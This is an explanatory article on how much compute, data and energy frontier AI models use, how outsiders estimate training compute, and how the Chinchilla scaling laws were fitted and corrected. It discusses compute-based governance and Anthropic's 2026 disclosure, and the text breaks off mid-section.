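# How much compute, data and energy frontier AI needs, and whether limiting them reduces risk

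## What frontier AI is made from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, which contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers tune the weights by running text and other data through thousands of specialised chips. This requires computation ("compute"), data, electricity and skilled researchers' time. Some of these inputs leave traces that outsiders can measure, which has made them a target for policy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train, and in 2026 researchers and at least one leading company began to discuss limits on the compute used for AI research itself. All these measures aim to reduce danger by restricting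 an input, but nobody knows exactly how much of any input a dangerous system would need.

### Units

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten (10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that others are usually compared with, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. A person doing one sum a second would need about 30 million years to do what an H100 can do in one second.

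Chips in real training runs run at perhaps a third of their peak speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. A smaller cluster can do the same training more slowly, and 10,000 H100s would take a little under a year.

### Where a developer's compute goes

Long before the final training run, researchers test ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a different mix of data, in mostly small experiments. The next stage is pretraining, which is general and teaches the model to predict text or other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems and tasks, and the training process rewards good answers. Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes compute every time a customer asks something. Developers also use inference themselves to test models, write code and, increasingly, do research.

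These uses overlap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes public accounts of how AI companies use their chips. It sorts the compute into serving customers, monitoring for misuse, research that makes models more capable, other research, and idle machines. The paper counts the attempts a model makes during RL as internal inference, because the chips are running a model at that moment, even though the purpose is training. It also separates out the portion of customer traffic that developers later train on.

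For most of the big developers, the split between these uses is known only roughly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for inference. In 2024 the share for R&D was higher, and most of it went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. The training compute usually quoted for a model therefore leaves out most of the compute the developer used to learn how to train it.

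Spending data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI also broke down the 2025 costs of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures are rougher because they come from press reports of the company's projections.

| Developer and period | R&D compute ($m) | Inference compute ($m) | Staff and everything else ($m) | R&D compute as share of all costs |
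|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 42% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 142 | 38 | 134 | 45% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 9 | 120 | 59% |

Inference has not crowded out research at Anthropic as its customers have multiplied. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers. In the 2025 figures above, inference took about 40% of the compute bill. The two sets of accounts may not be strictly comparable, but they don't show research's share falling. The bill has grown very fast, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

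None of these figures separates pretraining from reinforcement learning, a gap that matters for any rule that counts only one of them.

### What can replace what

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which need human talent. If a developer could easily swap one input for another, restricting any single one would achieve little.

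Chips and electricity cannot replace each other, but newer chips can do more computation with the same power. OpenAI's data centres drew on about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimate that the company's computing power rose about 17-fold over the same two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Newer chips therefore reduced the power needed per H100-equivalent from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1.

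Data and compute can substitute for each other, within limits. A developer short of data can train on the same text several times, or use compute to generate new examples with models. A developer short of compute can train a smaller model or choose the data more carefully.

Better algorithms are the closest substitute for compute, because they deliver the same performance with fewer operations. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017. Its inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers but had a new idea, which anyone could use for free once it was published.

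Ideas do have to be tested, though, and testing takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out the relation with a formula borrowed from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling labour while compute stays fixed multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling compute alone multiplies it by about 1.37, and doubling both doubles the pace. By the same formula, a developer that lost half its R&D compute would need about 1.8 times the labour to keep its old pace, and one that lost nine-tenths would need about 6.6 times. The exponents are a modelling choice, and the form of the equation assumes that enough labour can always make up for lost compute, however little compute is left. Tadepalli describes a stricter limit, in which researchers without compute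 cannot find out which of their ideas work. If that is more accurate, a chip shortage slows progress more than the formula implies.

For most of the history of AI, people did all the research, and developers could not get more researchers by buying more chips. AI systems are now starting to do some of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI agents run on the same chips as the experiments they design, so a limit on compute restricts both the experiments a developer can run and the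 research labour it can get from AI.

How much AI is speeding up its own development is disputed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that the extra compute accounts for much of the gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily settle the matter.

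### Why compute became the thing to govern

Most product regulation deals with use. A car or a drug, for example, has to meet a standard before anyone may sell it. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI but think them insufficient against the worst risks. A single copy of a trained model runs on comparatively little hardware, so the authorities would struggle to find every copy. Thieves can steal the weights, and a model may also do harm inside the company that made it, before any release. These are reasons to watch how developers make models, which means watching an input to that process.

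Their case for choosing compute rests on four properties. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. It is excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same processing time. It is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds. And a handful of companies control crucial steps in making the chips. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced AI chips. With those properties, the paper argues, governments could use compute to see who is building what, to steer capacity towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules. It rates the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same four tests:

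| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Data and algorithms are hard to regulate mainly because they are information. Their owners can keep them private, but once they are published, anyone can copy them for almost nothing and nobody can recall them. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Secrecy does work for a while, and the leading developers now publish less than they did. Anthropic described its cuts to the METR assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But companies keep trade secrets for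 their own reasons, and their secrecy gives regulators no means of control.

Talent is hard to measure, since citation counts are a poor guide to what a researcher will produce. Governments that respect privacy and freedom of association also have few acceptable ways to restrict talent beyond visas. The rating predates AI agents doing much research. Where agents replace people, research labour becomes as easy to count as the chips the agents run on.

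The ratings are the judgement of one group of researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, and the paper concedes that its focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, skews the result. Each "high" rating also has limits. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but a builder might hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and the images cannot show which programs the machines are running. Chips are easy to count, but the operations that went into a particular model are harder to count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that compute rules in the European Union and the United States have relied on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical check. Ansari also thinks that chipmaking will not stay concentrated, and that the period in which its concentration could support controls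 built into the hardware is about as long as engineers would need to develop them.

A further weakness is that a regime focused on large data centres will miss specialised systems that achieve impressive results with far less compute than a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues accept this and propose leaving small-scale computing alone, so other policies have to deal with any danger it poses.

Developers have made this argument too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company reports about itself. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Wheatley (2026) quoted this line in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive had asked the industry to slow down.

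### One run, one company, the world

People arguing about compute often conflate three quantities that differ by orders of magnitude: the compute used in a single training run, the total available to one developer, and the world's stock of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. At a third of peak speed, that many chips would perform nearly 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would have been huge a few years ago, would use about half a percent of that. With a million H100-equivalents, a developer could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

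The middle estimates for the other large developers are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The intervals are wide. DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of its business. The figures cover all the hardware each developer uses, whether owned or rented. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies.

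Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers together account for about 6 million, or 38% of the running chips. If new chips take six months to enter service instead of three, only about 12 million were running and the share is closer to half. The world's other chips are used for recommending videos, running other companies' models and much else, and many are for rent. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, which sharply increased Anthropic's total without requiring new chips.

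Different policies act on different quantities. A legal compute threshold applies to a single training run, so a developer can multiply its total compute several times over without any one model exceeding the threshold. A cap on R&D compute applies to the company's total, while export controls affect where the world's stock of compute ends up. How much any of these policies can achieve depends on how well anyone knows what a given level of capability requires as methods improve, and, if that is known only roughly, on whether a limit can still prevent a dangerous system or only delay it.

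## Estimating the compute used to train a model

Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, because competitors would learn something about their methods from the figure. Most available figures are therefore estimates by outsiders. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes the two usual ways to make these estimates. One is to count the operations that the model's design and training data require. The other is to calculate how many operations the chips could have performed in the time they ran.

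### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network multiplies incoming numbers by its parameters (another name for its weights) and adds up the results. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the network costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. In training, a second pass runs backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the first. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter for every token:

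training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same text more than once, each pass adds to the token count. Meta reports that its open model Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. With roughly 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Epoch AI lists.

The 6 in the short formula is an approximation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, breaks the arithmetic down by type of layer. The entries in a model's vocabulary table are parameters, but looking up a token there takes no arithmetic, so the formula can overcount for small models with large vocabularies. It can undercount for models trained on very long documents, because attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in a passage, takes more arithmetic as passages get longer without adding parameters. Some papers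 also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so their totals need doubling.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many alternative blocks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters, those that process a given token. If a model has eight times as many total parameters as active ones, using the total gives an estimate about eight times too high. Both numbers are public for open models, but the makers of closed models usually reveal neither.

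### Counting chips and time

The second method needs no knowledge of the model itself:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because they spend part of any run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%. Sevilla and colleagues suggested assuming 30% for language models.

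Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI said the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI assumed both the utilisation and the number format, which determines the peak speed, because OpenAI had given neither.

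Because of such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information. Utilisation is seldom the worst problem, since its usual range spans less than a factor of two. The length of the run can be harder to guess. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, so an estimator who assumes that a new run took as long as the last one will tend to underestimate the compute. Epoch AI also thinks that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, which sets a rough upper limit on the length to assume.

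### One model worked both ways

Vladimir Nesov, who analyses AI training on the forum LessWrong, offered a set of guesses about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series in December 2026, replying there to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov guessed that the model had about 450 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained it on 60 tokens per parameter, which makes 27 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives:

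6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov also put the hardware at about 25,000 H100s. If they ran for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the second method gives:

25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 8 × 10^25 FLOP

The close match is weak evidence that either figure is right. Nobody outside Anthropic knows any of the inputs, so anyone who already has a total in mind can choose a number of chips and days that produces it.

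If the model instead has 650 billion active parameters and was trained on 120 tokens for each of them, the estimate rises to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about four times as much. These assumptions are no less plausible at first glance, and Nesov had used them until that month.

| | Lower guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 450 billion | 650 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 60 | 120 |
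| Training tokens | 27 trillion | 78 trillion |
| Compute, counting operations | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| H100s | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Compute, from 90 days at 40% utilisation | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |

The jump is so large because the model's size enters the calculation twice when estimators set the amount of text as a multiple of the parameters. The formula is then 6 × (tokens per parameter) × (parameters)². A model 44% bigger needs about twice the compute, and doubling the tokens per parameter doubles it again. In the hardware-based estimate, half of the jump comes from using twice as many chips and half from the number format.

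### Where the estimates go wrong

Chips can store and multiply numbers with more or fewer digits. Training commonly uses a 16-bit format called BF16, but developers can save time by using FP8, a less precise 8-bit format. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, the ratio is 4.4, according to Nesov. A total in FLOP does not show which format the developer used, and Epoch AI does not adjust for the difference. Two companies could therefore run identical clusters for three months and truthfully report totals that differ by a factor of two or more. For poorly documented models, estimators have to guess the format. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits. Epoch AI thinks this omission alone could change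 the compute estimate fourfold.

The simple formula describes pretraining, so an estimate based only on the size of the pretraining data misses the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, writing an attempt at a problem needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, and learning from the attempt takes about 6 more. If the 450-billion-parameter model wrote ten trillion tokens of attempts, the writing would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of its pretraining compute, and learning from all of them would take another 2.7 × 10^25. The hardware method can instead overestimate the compute used, because chips that generate text one token at a time often run far below their peak speed. Estimates can also differ over what counts as training. Dean and Larsen class the attempts as internal inference, so a developer that followed their accounting could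 leave the writing out of its training compute.

A better model does not always take more compute to train, and this matters more for estimates as reinforcement learning grows. OpenAI trained GPT-5, its main release of 2025, with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, the company had concentrated on scaling up post-training, the stages after pretraining, and doing this on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long or needed too much compute for experiments.

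Developers also build many releases on one base model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its existing model V3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the pair as one model, which is sensible for counting large training runs but doesn't settle how much compute R1 took. If a company spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on a base model and then adds 2 × 10^25 for each of three successive updates, the third update took either 2 × 10^25 or 1.3 × 10^26, depending on whether the count includes the earlier training. Epoch AI includes the base model in its totals and records fine-tuning separately. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pretraining existing models in this way, and that one recent Claude model may also have learned from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Anyone estimating the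 compute for a distilled model has to decide whether to include any of the larger model's compute.

Often the only available evidence is a remark about training cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a mid-sized model from early 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. A cost of $40 million at $4 per H100-hour, with 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, would imply about 10^25 FLOP. A cost of $80 million at $2 per H100-hour, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, would imply more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the same remark, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

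### Epoch AI's database

Most public discussion of training compute draws on Epoch AI's database, which in June 2026 held 3,545 models dating back to 1950. The staff began with literature reviews, conference papers and lists that other researchers had compiled. They now follow company announcements, news and benchmark results, and run an automated web search for new models every week. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model counts as notable if, for example, it was the best of its time at a recognised task, cost more than a million dollars to train, or had more than a million monthly users. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and less complete for audio models and anything from before 2010.

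Epoch AI's database cannot include models that developers have never revealed, and the leading companies have had stronger systems internally than the ones they have released. It also lacks compute figures for many known models. For 2023, it had figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models.

Each entry has a grade. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, in each case with 90% confidence. The error can go either way, so the range for a speculative value spans nearly three orders of magnitude. The grade is based on the least certain of the compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than its grade suggests.

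When Epoch AI has too little information about a model for either of the standard methods, it can estimate the compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score, and takes the median over all the benchmarks. To test this, Epoch AI hid the true figures for some models and tried to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The estimate was 4.6 times the true compute for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

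An average error of 2.2 is respectable for a method that needs nothing from the developer, but the test used models from roughly the same period. Because algorithms improve, a curve fitted to last year's models will overestimate the compute used to train this year's. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It chose not to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, or for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on how much computation they do before answering. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore includes several of the best-known models of 2025 without a compute estimate.

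The entries that do have numbers rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of the hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and data |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remark about cost |
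| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier Claude models and rivals |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Known hardware and statements from xAI and Elon Musk |

Some estimates rest on little evidence, such as Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4, which it labels speculative. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1–4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Opus 4 was larger and so probably took more, and that Anthropic may have been working at the same scale as its competitors. From this, it estimated a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4.

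### How fast training compute has grown

Errors in individual entries distort a trend less, provided they are not all in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and grows tenfold in about 17 months. The cost of training has grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, because each dollar buys increasingly more computation. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, and multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in compute.

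The largest training run in Epoch AI's account is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year from that date, they would have reached nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026.

This trend tracks the models trained with the most compute, which are not necessarily the most capable. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at above 10^26 FLOP, but xAI's rivals competed with it using training runs that Epoch AI believes were much smaller. When it wrote about GPT-5, Epoch AI had already noticed that compute for the best-performing models was rising more slowly than people had expected a year earlier. Until late 2026, outsiders had little firm information about how far compute for those models had fallen behind that of the largest training runs.

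### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some took considerably less. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, and warned that rules which apply only above 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models. He said that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but that the matter had become too important to keep secret.

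McCandlish named no models and gave no totals. "Most" could mean nearly all of the year's releases or little more than half, and the models above the line could include the strongest. The statement also doesn't specify whether Anthropic counted 8-bit or 16-bit operations, whether the figure for an updated model includes the original training of its base, or how the company treats distillation from a larger model.

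backslashN reports that McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up that the compute figure includes post-training and RL. The figure therefore covers more than the record of pretraining loss that Anthropic published the same day. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the RL stage. Because the compute figure includes RL, the models below the line cannot have used a large amount of uncounted compute for it, although nobody outside the company can say how the total divides between the stages.

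McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. This claim is weaker evidence than the compute figure because, as he acknowledged, Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data. The disclosure does not directly show how much compute OpenAI or Google uses.

### How the outside estimates held up

Epoch AI's estimates mostly can't be checked against the disclosure. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes no Claude model later than Opus 4, which came out in 2025, so it has no estimates for the 2026 releases. The stated range for Opus 4 extends well below 10^26 FLOP. Still, if stronger models released a year later took less than 10^26, then either Opus 4 belongs in the lower part of that range or Anthropic used less compute on its successors than on Opus 4, and the disclosure doesn't show which.

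Nesov had estimated the compute used to train models released in 2026. He guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit format, using the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. He has since cut his estimate about fourfold, and now thinks several Opus releases probably fall below 10^26 FLOP.

When Nesov revised his estimate, he had to spread the error over several assumptions. He had based the original partly on Anthropic's price per token. Together with a guess at the company's profit margin, that price suggests what the model costs to run, which in turn suggests how many parameters are active. He had assumed that the chips serving customers reach 60–70% of their theoretical performance. A model half the size would fit the same prices only if they reached about 30%. Nesov settled on a combination of changes: 16-bit training instead of 8-bit, perhaps 40%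 utilisation when serving customers, 60 tokens per parameter instead of 120, and 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion.

All of these are reasonable, but the disclosure doesn't confirm any of them. It gives one upper limit, while Nesov's estimate depends on at least four quantities that he can adjust. A model with 350 billion active parameters, trained at the old ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, would have taken about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is also within the limit. The new estimate is better than the old one because it agrees with something Anthropic has said, but its details are just as uncertain.

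Nesov still places Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, above the line, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. This is consistent with McCandlish's statement, which was only about most models. But the correction also changes Nesov's forecasts. He had expected Anthropic's next, larger model, whose pretraining the company has postponed until January 2027, to use 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit format. He now expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit format.

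A fourfold error is not unusually large for this field. Epoch AI would allow a larger one in an entry it graded "Likely". Extrapolating the trend in the largest training runs would have been much less accurate. Extended to December 2026, that trend gives a figure about fifty times higher than the limit under which most of the year's Claude models fell. McCandlish attributes much of this gap to better algorithms. As long as algorithms keep improving, anyone who infers compute from capability will keep overestimating it.

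The size of a company's chip fleet is also a poor guide to how much compute it used to train a model. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. That is less than 2% of Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's compute bill in one quarter of 2026. Anthropic could have afforded far larger training runs than most of those it carried out.

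## Scaling laws: predicting performance from compute and data

The largest training runs cost too much for a developer to try several and keep the best. Researchers instead train many small models, measure how performance improves with model size and data, and extend the curve to the run they are planning. The formula for such a curve is called a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to decide how big a model to build, and forecasters use them to estimate how well a model trained with a given amount of compute should perform.

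Scaling laws predict pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. At one quarter, the loss would be 1.39. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, which is what a model would score if it always gave equal probability to four tokens, one of them correct.

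### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the best-known early laws. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute. Multiplying any one of these by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by a fixed factor, as long as the other two weren't in short supply. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and using ten times the compute multiplied it by about 0.89. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the network's shape (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) made little difference.

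Kaplan and colleagues advised using most new compute for bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.4 times bigger and training it on only 1.9 times as much text. The field largely followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, a DeepMind team found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) that these models were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of different sizes with each. If a model is too small, it can't make full use of the text, and if it is too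 big, the budget runs out before it has trained on enough text. The best size lies in between, and the team measured how it changed as the budget grew. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

The disagreement came partly from how training was scheduled. Developers usually make progressively smaller adjustments to the weights during a run, following a schedule set in advance. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models and measured some of their losses partway through. A model at that point does worse than one whose schedule was meant to end there, so training on less text looked less effective than it is. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

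To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, to train a model a quarter of the size on more than four times as much text. This model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on the great majority of tasks.

### The formula and the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single equation to the results of all their runs:

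L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast those two terms shrink. Fitting the law means adjusting the five constants E, A, B, α and β until the predicted losses match the measured ones as closely as possible. The published fit was:

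L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

The best split of a compute budget C follows from this equation and the rule that C ≈ 6ND. If the budget is fixed, a developer who makes the model 1% bigger must train it on about 1% less text. This lowers the size term by α per cent and raises the data term by β per cent. At the best split the two changes cancel out, so that:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives:

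N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent on C/6 is exactly one half, and parameters and tokens grow at the same rate.

For Gopher's budget, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. The published constants give a G of about 1.30 and an exponent of 0.456, so N is about 40 billion parameters. Dividing 9.6 × 10^22 by N gives 2.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is 1.92, which consists of a floor of 1.69, plus 0.10 for limited model size and 0.12 for limited data.

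The equation's estimate of 40 billion parameters is well below the 70 billion in the model the team built, which was close to the size their other methods had suggested. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the equation gave smaller models than the other methods did, and attributed this to a slight curve in the data that their straight-line trends ignored.

### The error in the published fit

The main cause turned out to be a fault in the fitting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the paper. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. Fitting the same equation to these points produced different constants:

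L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original authors confirmed that their software had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best values. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to shift the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

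With the corrected constants, the best use of Gopher's budget is a model of 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly Chinchilla. The practical advice therefore survived, and a survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that it has since held up against sizable perturbations. But anyone who had used the published equation to forecast loss had the wrong numbers, and the error grows with scale:

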